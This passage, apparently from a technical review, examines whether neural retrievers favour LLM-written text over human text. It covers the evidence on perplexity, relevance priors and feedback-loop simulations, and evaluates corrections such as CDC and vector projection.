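The correlations with perplexity and word rarity had the expected signs and were statistically significant for all five label-trained retrievers, but almost any correlation would be significant with this many pairs. Even the strongest, ANCE's −0.033 for perplexity, accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

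Most of that variation comes from differences in what the documents are about. A weak correlation across all documents therefore doesn't rule out an effect on which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher, since their scores are usually close. Taken at face value, ANCE's correlation implies that a passage scores 0.033 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation that perplexity falls. On MS MARCO, LLM rewrites have perplexity 0.274 standard deviations lower than the originals, so a rewrite would score about 0.009 standard deviations higher on average.

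The effect of a 0.009 gain on ranking depends on how much the two scores differ for other reasons. If those differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain raises the rewrite's chance of ranking above the original from 50% to about 52%. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance rises to about 67%. Huang and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, so we can't tell from their correlations how much of the bias perplexity could explain.

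The correlations may also understate the relationship. Huang and colleagues appear to use perplexity rather than its logarithm, so a few garbled passages with extremely high perplexity could strongly influence the result.

### Why averages and individual pairs can disagree

The invented numbers below show how these tiny correlations can be true even though average perplexity and average score had correlations below −0.8 in the temperature experiment. Each passage is rewritten at three temperatures, and each cell gives the perplexity and then the score of one rewrite.

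| Passage | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 0.77 | 18, 0.74 | 19, 0.71 |
| B | 17, 0.63 | 18, 0.64 | 19, 0.65 |
| C | 23, 0.77 | 24, 0.78 | 25, 0.79 |
| D | 23, 0.63 | 24, 0.60 | 25, 0.57 |
| Average | 20, 0.70 | 21, 0.69 | 22, 0.68 |

The three averages lie on a straight downward line, so their correlation is −1. Across the 12 individual results, the correlation is −0.03, because the passages differ from one another far more than the averages do. The more predictable version always scores higher for passages A and D and always scores lower for B and C, so it scores higher in exactly 50% of comparisons.

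Now suppose that every passage's score had instead fallen by 0.01 at each step. The averages and the overall correlation of −0.03 would be the same, but the more predictable version would score higher in every pair. Neither kind of correlation can distinguish a retriever that consistently favours the more predictable version from one that does so only half the time. The agreement test is more informative, despite the doubts about the head, because it counts how often the more predictable version in each pair scores higher.

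Wang and colleagues could run such a count on their existing rewrites. They would compare each passage's temperature 0 version with its temperature 1 version, and measure perplexity with an unmodified BERT. That would keep the subject and the writer the same and avoid the problem with the reattached head.

### Longer rewrites

Length is one feature that could affect scores and correlate with perplexity. A longer passage gives a language model more context for predicting later words. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* notes that a new word raises perplexity most in a short sentence.

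Huang and colleagues tested longer rewrites by Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompt suggested adding about 10% to the length, but the rewrites were on average 3% to 45% longer than the human passages, depending on the collection.

The preference for LLM text persisted but weakened. Across the 70 results for the label-trained retrievers, the average ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.105 to −0.047, and the number of significant preferences for LLM text fell from 61 to 34. Five results showed a significant preference for human text, four of them on HotpotQA, where the new versions were 36% longer than the human passages.

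Shortness therefore can't explain the whole preference, but it may explain a substantial part. If perplexity were the only cause and the longer versions were as predictable as the old ones, the preference should not have shrunk. But Huang and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the longer versions.

Some of the reduction in the length test may come from the change of LLM rather than from length. On five of the datasets, the researchers separately tested rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The average preference was −0.123 for Llama 2's rewrites, −0.091 for Qwen3-32B's and −0.062 for the longer versions by Qwen2.5-7B. Switching to another LLM can thus reduce the preference noticeably.

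### How to vary perplexity alone

A direct test would change a passage's perplexity while keeping its meaning, length, vocabulary and writer the same. No published experiment seems to have done this. The temperature experiment also changes the wording, and the corrected sentences in ABNIRML differ from the faulty ones in spelling and clarity as well as perplexity.

Reordering the parts of a sentence comes close to isolating the effect of perplexity. "An egg is hard after ten minutes in boiling water" and "After ten minutes in boiling water, an egg is hard" give the same answer in the same ten words, so their length, word rarity and BM25 score are identical. But a language model will usually give them different perplexities. Researchers could build many such pairs and count how often a retriever scores the more predictable version higher.

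A test that compares more and less predictable versions of a passage would have to control for position, because Huang and colleagues cite evidence that retrievers favour passages whose key information comes early. The more predictable version should therefore open with the query's words in half of the pairs. It would also help to measure perplexity with both a masked and a left-to-right model, and to keep only the pairs in which both models give the same version the lower perplexity.

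A second experiment could separate the effect of perplexity from that of LLM style. Researchers would collect several human-written and several LLM-written versions of each passage, then pick pairs in which the human version has lower perplexity. Retrievers should favour the human version in these pairs if they respond to perplexity, but still favour the LLM version if they respond to some other feature of LLM writing.

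Both experiments would be most informative on the BERT retrievers that Huang and colleagues trained with different negatives. If retrievers learn to reward low perplexity because of the contrast between labelled and unlabelled passages, the effect should be clear after training with hard negatives and close to zero after training with in-batch negatives alone. If the effect comes from what language modelling and retrieval have in common, it should appear after both kinds of training.

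## Is favouring fluent, self-contained text an error?

A preference for fluent text is harmless to searchers when two passages answer the query equally well, but not when it ranks a polished passage above a better answer. It also harms writers when their work drops out of the results because of its style.

There is a respectable argument for judging a document before looking at the query. Let $R=1$ mean that document $d$ answers query $q$, and $R=0$ that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

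$$\frac{P(R=1\mid q,d)}{P(R=0\mid q,d)}=\frac{P(q\mid d,R=1)}{P(q\mid d,R=0)}\cdot\frac{P(R=1\mid d)}{P(R=0\mid d)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the query fits the document. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the document. Suppose that a complete paragraph answers one query in 100, a fragment answers one in 1,000, and the first factor is 90 for both. The paragraph then has a 48% chance of being relevant and the fragment has an 8% chance, so ranking the paragraph higher is correct.

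The calculation fails if the odds come from the wrong collection. In a set of repair notes, fragments might answer queries as often as full paragraphs do. A retriever that learned its odds from a different collection would still rank a fragment below a full paragraph unless the first factor was about ten times as large for the fragment.

### Quality signals in older search engines

Search engines used signals of this kind long before neural retrievers. PageRank, the best known, scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. Valentini and colleagues list others that researchers have tried, including citations, readability and document length. Link analysis and simple classifiers of a page's content also helped operators keep spam out of their results.

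These older priors were design choices. An operator who adds PageRank to a score chooses its weight and can lower it for a collection where links mean little. A prior that a retriever learns from relevance labels has no separate weight to adjust, and the operator may not know it exists.

Readers need some of the qualities that retrievers learn to favour. A caption or a list item often makes no sense outside its page, so a search system that returns single passages should probably prefer a paragraph that can be understood on its own.

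### Deleting passages that answer nothing

Chang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning*, tested how much of a collection an operator can delete based on quality alone. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on MS MARCO's positive and negative passages without the queries, so QualT5, as they called it, could learn only how the two groups differ as documents. They then deleted the lowest-scoring passages and ran four search systems over the rest. The table shows the most they could delete while still ruling out a loss of more than 5% in ranking accuracy. It covers 97 queries with thorough relevance judgements, about 213 per query. SPLADE is a neural retriever that represents a text as a set of word weights.

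| How the researchers chose passages to delete | BM25 | TAS-B | SPLADE | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Highest perplexity under GPT-2 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Highest perplexity under T5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Lowest QualT5 score | 30% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

QualT5 could remove at least a quarter of the passages in every system, while deleting passages by perplexity worked about as well as deleting them at random. In a separate test, GPT-2 perplexity separated passages known to answer a query from the rest with an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance, while QualT5 reached 0.68. So the case for a learned prior doesn't extend to perplexity. If a retriever rewards low perplexity as such, it rewards something almost unrelated to whether a passage answers a query.

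Removing passages with QualT5 saves a moderate amount of time and storage. Its smallest version takes 0.13 milliseconds to score a passage, compared with 0.94 to compute a TAS-B vector, so it reduces total processing time once it removes more than about 14% of the passages. Using it to delete a quarter of the collection shrank the BM25 index by 24.3% and cut search time by 9.8%.

The learned notion of quality also worked on biomedical papers about COVID-19. Pruning made BM25 and TAS-B clearly more accurate, and removing 30% of the collection did not harm the two stronger systems. This is probably the best evidence that a prior learned on MS MARCO can be useful elsewhere.

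But these tests can miss some of the damage, because a deleted passage counts as a loss only if somebody labelled it relevant. On the MS MARCO development queries, which have about one label each, the largest QualT5 model could delete 60% of the passages without hurting BM25, but on the thoroughly judged queries it could delete only 30%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the sparse MS MARCO labels it learned from, which would make passages look useless merely because they resemble ones that editors rarely pick.

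They also looked at the passages the smallest model would discard. Its 1,300 lowest-scoring passages, out of 8.8 million, included a bare list of HBO channel numbers. The list is terrible prose, but it answers the query "hbo hd channel number".

### Are relevant documents harder to find?

The channel list is an example of a document that is relevant but has a low prior. To measure how such documents fare, Valentini and colleagues use findability, an existing measure of how high a document ranks for the queries it answers:

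$$F(d)=\frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q\in Q_d}s(p_q),\qquad s(p_q)=\begin{cases}1/p_q & \text{if } p_q\le 100\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q_d$ is the set of queries for which $d$ is relevant, and $p_q$ is the rank of $d$ for query $q$. A document that ranks first for one query, fourth for another and outside the top 100 for a third has a findability of (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.42.

The researchers divided the relevant documents in each of 11 datasets into three equal groups by relevance prior and compared the groups' average findability. For all three neural retrievers, high-prior documents were easier to find in most datasets. The trend was strong in six datasets, including MS MARCO, Natural Questions, MIRACL and LoTTE, and weaker in the other five, including SciFact and FiQA. BM25 showed no consistent trend. With BM25, findability rose with the prior on LoTTE and DBpedia, fell on MIRACL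 and Climate-FEVER, and stayed flat on MS MARCO.

LoTTE is the clearest case of a prior that doesn't suit the collection. Its theoretical answers get high priors, but its labels barely favour them. Its practical answers are harder to find than the theoretical ones. Some of that gap must have another cause, because the practical answers are also harder to find with BM25.

On MIRACL, BM25 shows the opposite trend to the neural retrievers, so easier queries are a less plausible explanation for the neural trend there. But MIRACL's questions came from the openings of articles, so favouring introductions is right for this benchmark. Whether it is right for Wikipedia's readers depends on how often they want a fact from the middle of an article.

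Other differences between documents could also produce these trends. Longer documents tend to have higher priors in most of the datasets, and a text full of names may attract more specific queries. A document's score also depends on how many other documents are relevant to the same query. If a query has ten relevant documents and a perfect retriever ranks them in the top ten, their average score is 0.29, while the only relevant document for another query can score 1.

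### Matched pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs

To reduce these problems, Valentini and colleagues sampled 1,000 MIRACL paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior's range and paired each with the most similar paragraph from the bottom tenth. They matched on ten features:

- how often the text mentions people, places, organisations, other names and numbers (five features);
- perplexity, average word rarity and variety of vocabulary;
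- length;
- the paragraph's position in its article.

Low-prior paragraphs rarely have real queries, so GPT-4.1-mini wrote four for each paragraph: a ten-word summary, a more general version of that summary, a short question based on the general version, and a search request. All three neural retrievers found high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily than low-prior ones. The gap was much smaller for BM25.

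The pairs match on perplexity and length, so neither can easily account for the result. The artificial queries are a weaker point. One published pair matches an article on the National Railway Museum in York with one on a commercial building that a small Iowa town put up after a fire in 1910. The question written for the second article is how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters to keep their economies stable. An article on one building hardly answers that, and a good retriever should rank many other pages above it.

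The museum's question is just as broad, so both sides of the pair have this problem. But broad questions probably suit documents on broad subjects better, and those documents often have high priors. The small gap for BM25 is somewhat reassuring, though BM25 may do badly on both kinds of document when a broad question shares few words with either.

Valentini and colleagues show a cause directly only in their experiment with the planted marker, and they don't claim to have proved that the prior causes the gap on real benchmarks. They found no fall in overall effectiveness, but some documents lose out relative to others. They accept that part of this loss is justified, since badly formatted commercial pages in MS MARCO are unlikely to answer most queries. They are concerned about practical guides and paragraphs from later in an article, which annotators seldom mark as relevant even though they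 are no less relevant.

An average can hide a loss of this kind. Suppose 90 of 100 test queries have high-prior answers, and the prior raises the average score by 0.02 on those and lowers it by 0.10 on the other ten. The overall average still rises by 0.008. If a benchmark's labels favour complete introductions, its average gives little weight to the queries whose scores fall.

### When surface features beat the answer

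Ranking a document without the answer above one that contains it is clearly an error. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built document pairs to test for this. They started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". They used a template to turn each fact into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?") and kept only facts that a single sentence in the text states in full. Because they knew which sentence held the answer, they could move it, remove it or surround it with other material.

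The first tests changed one thing at a time, using 250 questions each. Retrievers scored documents higher when the answer sentence came first than when it came later, and when it stood alone than when the rest of the document followed it. Scores were also higher when the document and the question used the same form of a name, for example "US" in both rather than "United States" in one. These effects were often more consistent across questions than the effect of the document containing the answer.

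The researchers then combined the biases. One document in each pair repeats the name of the question's subject twice and adds a sentence that mentions the subject but doesn't give the answer. The other contains the answer sentence, with the same four sentences from an unrelated document before and after it. For a question about the publisher of a video game, the first document gives the game's title three times and reports mixed reviews. The second names the publisher between two copies of a description of a Nigerian town.

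All eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in at most 8% of pairs. Contriever trained without labels and RetroMAE each chose it once in 250 pairs. The best retriever, ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, chose it only 20 times.

This is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence against favouring fluent text, because the winning document is short, repetitive and not well written. The losing document is hardly self-contained either, since eight of its nine sentences are unrelated to the question. A bi-encoder has to fit all nine into one vector, and few real passages surround an answer with so much irrelevant text. The experiment shows that surface features can outweigh an answer when several of them favour the same document, but not how often that happens in an ordinary collection.

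Relevance labels can't be the only cause, because Contriever failed without having seen any. Label training even helped in the simpler test of whether a document contained the answer. Without such training, Contriever tended to score documents with the answer lower than those without it, while the label-trained Dragon+ clearly scored them higher.

Fayyaz and colleagues also passed documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to see how retrieval errors affect the models' answers. With the document that contained the answer, the two models were right 93.6% and 88.0% of the time. With the short document that lacked it, they did about as well as with no document. The researchers then added a false answer to the short document, and the retrievers they tested preferred it to the document with the correct answer every time. The models did worse with this false document than with no document, a fall that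 Fayyaz and colleagues put at 34%. That figure is close to a worst case, because the only document the model received contained a planted falsehood.

### Could LLM text crowd out human text?

A small preference might matter more if it compounds. In that case, search systems rank LLM-written pages highly, other LLMs read those pages and write more, and human text gradually disappears from search results.

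In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this with 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. They began with a collection of human-written text and added five LLM-written documents per question. In each later round, a search system retrieved documents, five LLMs wrote answers from them, and the answers were added to the collection. The search systems stayed the same.

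After the first addition, LLM text filled 67% to 80% of the top five places under Contriever and 81% to 86% under BGE, but only 20% to 58% under BM25. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 in every dataset.

Much of this could happen without any stylistic preference. The LLMs wrote their documents to answer these questions, so many of the documents deserved a high rank, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. BGE showed almost no preference for LLM text when Huang and colleagues tested it on rewrites with the same meaning, yet here it ranked LLM text in more than four-fifths of the top places. The number of LLM documents also matters, because if every round adds five per question, ten rounds produce 50, enough to fill the top 50 by themselves.

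The effect on accuracy is more worrying than the change of authorship. Adding the first LLM documents usually made the top five more likely to contain a correct answer, but from the first round to the last, that likelihood fell by an average of 21% on Natural Questions and 19% on PopQA. When an LLM got a question wrong, its documents pushed correct human ones down the list, and later rounds had less chance of recovering the right answer. The LLMs' own answers stayed about as accurate as before, but a person who reads the search results instead of the LLM's summary would notice the decline.

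In *Spiral of Silence*, the loop runs only through the collection. In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied a longer loop in recommender systems, where LLM text enters the items on offer, then the record of what users read, and then the training data for the next model. They compared a phase dominated by human text, one where the two sources coexist, and one dominated by LLM text. They found source bias on three datasets from different fields, and signs that it grows as the loop continues. This fits Xion and Nejdl's finding that training on LLM rewrites moves retrievers towards LLM text.

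Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more recent simulation in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries and had GPT-5-nano combine them into 20 more pages per query. When these pages made up 67% of the pool, they held 81% of the top ten places under BM25 and 80% under an LLM re-ranker. BM25 can't reward fluency, so the similar figures suggest that something else favoured the new pages. They had told GPT-5-nano to include important keywords, and the new pages were also correct more often than Google's (67% against 52%). The accuracy of the final answers stayed at 68% to 70%.

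The simulations show that LLM text can take over search results, but they don't isolate a preference for its style. The text's useful content and quantity could explain most of this effect.

There is still little field evidence. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that an LLM had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the highest PageRank and 27.5% on those with the lowest. A search engine that gives weight to links will therefore tend to show a smaller share of LLM text than the web contains, which could offset a neural retriever's preference for it.

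Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the sources cited in the answers as AI-generated. That is lower than the share for the web as a whole, but the two figures come from different detection methods and cover different subjects. Neither study compares pages written by humans and by LLMs that answer equally well, so they can't show whether live search engines have source bias.

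### Exploiting the preference

Valentini and colleagues warn that someone who knows which features carry a high prior could write documents that rank higher than they deserve. They leave open how serious this is in practice. Site owners can manipulate links too, but they have only partial control over who links to them and full control over their own wording, so style is probably easier to fake.

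Fluent text doesn't always rank highly, though. Yu and colleagues ran a second simulation in which the added pages read smoothly but contained false names and numbers. When these pages made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and less than 0.1% under the LLM re-ranker. The LLM that wrote the final answers rarely cited them, and its accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%. GPT-5-nano wrote the pages without access to Google's results, so the re-ranker may have rejected them for poor relevance rather than for their errors.

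## Corrections for the preference, and what their results show

Researchers have tried to correct source bias by adjusting the scores, the document vectors, the retriever's training, or the LLM that writes the text. A correction can work even if its designers are wrong about the cause, so a drop in source bias isn't necessarily evidence for their explanation.

### Subtracting the effect of perplexity

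Wang and colleagues call their method Causal Diagnosis and Correction, or CDC. In the diagnosis stage, they take 128 pairs of a query and a relevant human-written passage from the training data, and Llama 2 rewrites each passage. They record the retriever's score and the BERT perplexity of both versions, then run the two regressions behind their causal estimate to get $\hat\beta_2$, the change in score for each unit of log perplexity. In the correction stage, CDC subtracts the part of each score that it attributes to perplexity:

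$$\tilde R_{q,d}=\hat R_{q,d}-\hat\beta_2P_d$$

Here $\hat R_{q,d}$ is the retriever's score, $P_d$ is the passage's log perplexity and $\tilde R_{q,d}$ is the corrected score. Since $\hat\beta_2$ is usually negative, the subtraction raises every score, and raises those of unpredictable passages most.

The example below uses −9.32, the estimate for the BERT retriever on DL19, with invented scores and perplexities.

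| Passage | Original score | Log perplexity | Amount added | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 100.0 | 2.00 | 18.6 | 118.6 |
| LLM rewrite of it | 104.1 | 1.56 | 14.5 | 118.6 |
| Technical passage on a related subject | 96.0 | 3.00 | 28.0 | 124.0 |

The rewrite loses its 4.1-point lead and ties with the original. If it had led by only 2 points, the original would now rank higher. But the technical passage moves from last place to first just because its words are hard to predict. CDC can't distinguish between passages that are unpredictable because a person wrote them, because of their subject, or because their text is garbled.

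Wang and colleagues limit this risk by correcting only the top ten candidates for each query. Correcting more candidates reduces the preference for LLM text further but may also reduce accuracy a little. The operator can compute each document's perplexity in advance and store it with the vector, so searches barely slow down. Preparing the documents could take much longer, though. If BERT hides one token at a time, a 200-token passage takes 200 runs of the network, compared with one run to compute its vector.

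### How well CDC works

Wang and colleagues estimated one coefficient per retriever from DL19's training data and used it on three collections. The table gives results for the top three ranks, averaged over five random draws of the 128 pairs.

| Retriever | DL19: Relative Δ | DL19: NDCG@3 | TREC-COVID: Relative Δ | TREC-COVID: NDCG@3 | SCIDOCS: Relative Δ | SCIDOCS: NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
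| BERT | −23.68 → +5.90 | 75.92 → 77.65 | −39.58 → −18.40 | 53.72 → 45.88 | −2.85 → +29.19 | 10.80 → 10.44 |
| RoBERTa | −36.32 → +4.45 | 72.79 → 71.33 | −48.14 → −10.51 | 46.31 → 45.86 | −30.90 → +32.13 | 8.85 → 8.24 |
| ANCE | −21.03 → +34.95 | 69.41 → 67.73 | −33.59 → −1.94 | 71.01 → 69.94 | −1.57 → +26.26 | 12.73 → 12.31 |
| TAS-B | −49.17 → −9.97 | 74.97 → 75.63 | −73.36 → −37.42 | 63.95 → 62.84 | −1.90 → +23.48 | 15.04 → 14.15 |
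| Contriever | −21.93 → −5.33 | 72.61 → 73.83 | −62.26 → −31.33 | 63.17 → 61.35 | −6.96 → +1.63 | 15.45 → 15.09 |
| coCondenser | −18.99 → +9.60 | 75.50 → 75.36 | −67.95 → −45.39 | 70.94 → 71.07 | −5.95 → +1.06 | 13.93 → 13.79 |

All 18 results moved towards human text, each by a statistically significant amount. But ten ended with a preference for human text, and in five the final preference was stronger than the original. On SCIDOCS, every retriever except RoBERTa started within 7 points of neutral, and the average size of the preference across all six retrievers more than doubled, from 8 to 19.

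A coefficient estimated on one collection can be far too large for another. BERT's estimate was −9.32 on DL19 but −2.44 on SCIDOCS, so a correction based on DL19 would be nearly four times the right size for SCIDOCS. Results also depend on which training pairs are drawn. ANCE's result on DL19 had a standard deviation of 11.5 points across the five draws, although its average of +34.95 is too high to be due to chance in the sampling.

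Accuracy fell in 14 of the 18 tests, usually by less than 2 points. The exception is BERT on TREC-COVID, which lost 7.8 points, about 15% of its accuracy. Only four of the 18 changes are statistically significant: that loss, smaller losses for TAS-B and Contriever on SCIDOCS, and BERT's gain on DL19.

The researchers also used the DL19 coefficients on SciFact passages that four different LLMs had rewritten. The preference weakened in 19 of 24 tests, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. CDC again overshot in some cases. For example, BERT was almost neutral towards Mistral's rewrites before the correction, at +0.73, but favoured human text afterwards, at +13.07.

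### Does CDC's success support the perplexity account?

Wang and colleagues present CDC mainly as further validation of their explanation. But its diagnosis stage fits the coefficient to the score gap between human and LLM text, so subtracting the coefficient's contribution closes the average gap in the calibration pairs regardless of what caused the gap.

A correction for length would also remove the gap between human passages and LLM rewrites, even if the retriever ignores length. In the earlier example, human passages average 60 words and rewrites 56, and the coefficient was −0.005 per word. Subtracting the contribution of length raises the average score from 0.70 to 1.00 for human passages and from 0.72 to 1.00 for rewrites.

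Results on new collections are more informative because the coefficient wasn't fitted to them. If each retriever had a fixed response to perplexity, one coefficient should bring its bias close to zero on every collection. For coCondenser, the same correction left a bias of −45 on TREC-COVID and +10 on DL19.

The TREC-COVID results also fit the account poorly. RoBERTa's and ANCE's estimates on that collection were positive, though not significantly so, and a correction based on them would have favoured LLM text. The correction instead used the negative coefficients from DL19, and it reduced the bias. It therefore only had to favour high-perplexity text, which human passages tend to be, and didn't need an accurate estimate from TREC-COVID itself.

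A fairer test would compare CDC with a version that uses length instead of perplexity, with the same 128 pairs. If perplexity causes the bias, CDC should leave less bias on new collections and overcorrect less often.

### Removing a direction from the vectors

Huang and colleagues change the document vectors instead of the scores. They average the differences between the vectors of LLM rewrites and their human originals, then scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction $n$, they replace each document vector $v$ with

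$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

The dot product $v\cdot n$ measures how far the document lies along the direction, and the subtraction sets that component to zero. For a query vector $u$, the new score is

$$u\cdot v'=u\cdot v-(u\cdot n)(v\cdot n)$$

Suppose $n$ is (1, 0), the query is (0.5, 0.8), the human passage is (0.2, 0.9) and its rewrite is (0.3, 0.9). The human passage scores 0.82 and the rewrite scores 0.87. Projection sets the first entry of both passages to zero, so both then score 0.72. Unlike CDC, this correction depends on the query. If the query has no component along $n$, no score changes.

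The formula is symmetric in the query and the document, so projecting the query vector gives the same scores. An operator could leave a large index unchanged and make one small calculation per search. The method requires no retraining and, at search time, no information about who wrote a document.

To test whether the direction carries over to new material, the researchers evaluated each dataset with a direction estimated from 1,100 pairs in the other datasets. The table covers the 14 Cocktail datasets, and its last column uses absolute values.

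| Retriever | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Share of the average remaining | Share of the average size remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 → −0.014 | 13% | 39% |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 → −0.039 | 39% | 44% |
| coCondenser | −0.104 → −0.055 | 53% | 54% |
| TAS-B | −0.115 → −0.071 | 62% | 62% |
| DRAGON | −0.099 → −0.067 | 68% | 67% |

The 13% for ANCE overstates how well the method works, because half of ANCE's datasets ended with a preference for human text, which offset the others. Still, all 70 results moved towards human text, and the preference became weaker in 68 of them. The largest overshoot was ANCE on SciFact, which went from −0.025 to +0.095.

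In an earlier version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated the direction from 1,000 pairs in each test dataset. ANCE's average fell to 10% of its original value, but the average size of its preference rose slightly, from 0.106 to 0.117. On DL20, a set of web queries, the preference changed from −0.034 to +0.270. A direction estimated from several datasets may work better because it is less specific to one subject.

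The accuracy figures also come from that earlier version. Average NDCG@5 changed by at most 0.003 for any retriever. The largest single loss was again ANCE's on DL20, from 0.716 to 0.671. The researchers don't report accuracy for the version that takes its direction from other datasets.

Huang and colleagues also compared projection with CDC, using the same original scores for five retrievers on five datasets. Projection left 51.2% of the bias and CDC left 64.5%. Most of the difference comes from ANCE, where the figures were 14.0% and 83.4%. For the other four retrievers together, the figures work out to about 58% and 61%.

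Repeating the projection with rewrites by Qwen3-32B weakened the preference in 23 of 25 cases. Between 24% and 52% of it remained, depending on the retriever. The method is therefore useful beyond Llama 2's style.

Projection has the same weakness as CDC as evidence about the cause of the preference. It removes an average difference between human and LLM vectors, which could reflect fluency, length, formatting or all three. Its success on unseen datasets shows that part of the preference follows a direction common to many subjects, but that direction may not come from relevance labels. A more direct test of whether labels cause the preference would remove the average difference between positives and negatives, estimated without any LLM text. If source bias fell by a similar amount, the evidence linking it to labels would be much stronger.

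The bias left in DRAGON and TAS-B suggests that a single direction also can't capture everything that rewriting changes. Huang and colleagues propose removing several directions at once, chosen to preserve relevance. Removing each additional direction would probably reduce the bias further, but it could also remove information the retriever needs.

### Changing the retriever or the writer

Dai and colleagues correct the retriever during training. They add a constraint to the training objective that penalises biased examples, and developers can adjust its strength. A simple penalty of this kind would be

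$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,\max\left(0,\;s(q,d^{\text{LLM}})-s(q,d^{\text{human}})\right)$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the usual ranking loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the LLM version scores 0.72 and the human version 0.70, the penalty is 0.02α. If the human version scores higher, there is no penalty.

This one-sided form can overcorrect. Suppose the LLM version scores 0.03 higher than the human version in one pair and 0.01 lower in another. Removing only the first gap leaves human text 0.005 ahead on average. A penalty on the difference in either direction would avoid this.

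Dai and colleagues report that their constraint reduces source bias to varying degrees and works with different neural retrievers. To use it, developers need LLM rewrites of training passages and have to retrain the retriever and recompute every document vector. The result offers little evidence about the cause of the bias, because the constraint trains the retriever directly on the outcome researchers want. A retriever could satisfy it by ignoring style or by learning to recognise LLM text and lower its score.

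The remaining option is to change the LLM that writes the text. Huang and colleagues cite *Mitigating Source Bias with LLM Alignment* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as an example. Such a change could help, because the strength of a retriever's preference varies with the LLM. In Wang and colleagues' SciFact tests, the uncorrected RoBERTa retriever had a Relative Δ of −35.4 with GPT-3.5's rewrites and −12.0 with GPT-4's.

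Aligning LLMs so that retrievers do not favor their text would leave search engines unchanged, but it could affect only new text from LLMs whose developers took part. Site owners want their pages to rank highly, so they would have little reason to choose one of these LLMs. Even if the alignment removed the bias completely, researchers could not tell which feature of the text had caused it unless they knew what the alignment had changed.

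### What each correction requires

The table also includes training on in-batch negatives alone, which left about a quarter of the average preference found with an added hard negative.

| Correction | What it needs | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 128 rewritten passages and the perplexity of each candidate | Scores of the top ten candidates | Accuracy usually falls by less than 2 points, but fell by 7.8 in one test |
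| Projection | 1,100 pairs of human passages and LLM rewrites | Document vectors, or equivalently query vectors | Little average loss of accuracy in the earlier version |
| Training constraint | LLM rewrites of training passages | The retriever | Retraining and a new index |
| Aligning the LLM | Control over the LLM that writes the text | Future text from that LLM | Retraining the LLM, with no effect on existing pages |
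| In-batch negatives only | Existing relevance labels | The retriever | Retraining, a new index and NDCG@5 of 0.475 instead of 0.493 |

Projection looks like the best first choice for an operator with a working retriever. It leaves no more bias than CDC on average, needs no perplexity calculations and seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The operator should still test it on their own collection, since the ANCE results show that average bias can be small even when there are large preferences in both directions.

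### Should rankings favour human text?

Wang and colleagues accept that a preference for LLM text is not always harmful. A rewrite may be more coherent and pleasant to read, which would benefit searchers. But if rewrites outrank originals, authors lose readers and have less reason to write. Wang and colleagues leave the balance to the operator, who can make CDC favour human text more strongly at some risk to accuracy. Dai and colleagues' constraint has a similar setting.

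The argument from readability is weaker for the passages in these experiments, because annotators judged most of the rewrites no better than the originals. If the original were ranked first, the searcher would lose almost nothing and the original's author would benefit, which is a good reason to correct the order of two versions of the same passage.

CDC and projection also change the order of passages with different content. A clear LLM-written answer could fall below a worse human one, and plainly written human text can also be ranked lower. CDC adds less to the score of a human explanation in simple, predictable sentences than to the score of an obscure one. Detecting near-copies and showing the earliest version would protect authors more precisely, but it would not protect human work that an LLM has summarised or combined with other sources.

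The division between human and LLM text is also less clear outside these experiments. Someone writing in a second language might use an LLM to fix the grammar of an original article, and a correction that lowers the score of LLM-like prose would then penalise a human author. A site owner could get around CDC by generating text at a higher temperature, which raises its perplexity without making it more original.

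Favoring human text may be justified if LLM text threatens the supply of new human work, but that is a policy choice, not a correction of a measurement error. The +29 on SCIDOCS after CDC is a bias against LLM text by any standard that counts BERT's −24 on DL19 as a bias against human writers. An operator who chooses to favor human text should say so and measure how many good answers searchers lose as a result.
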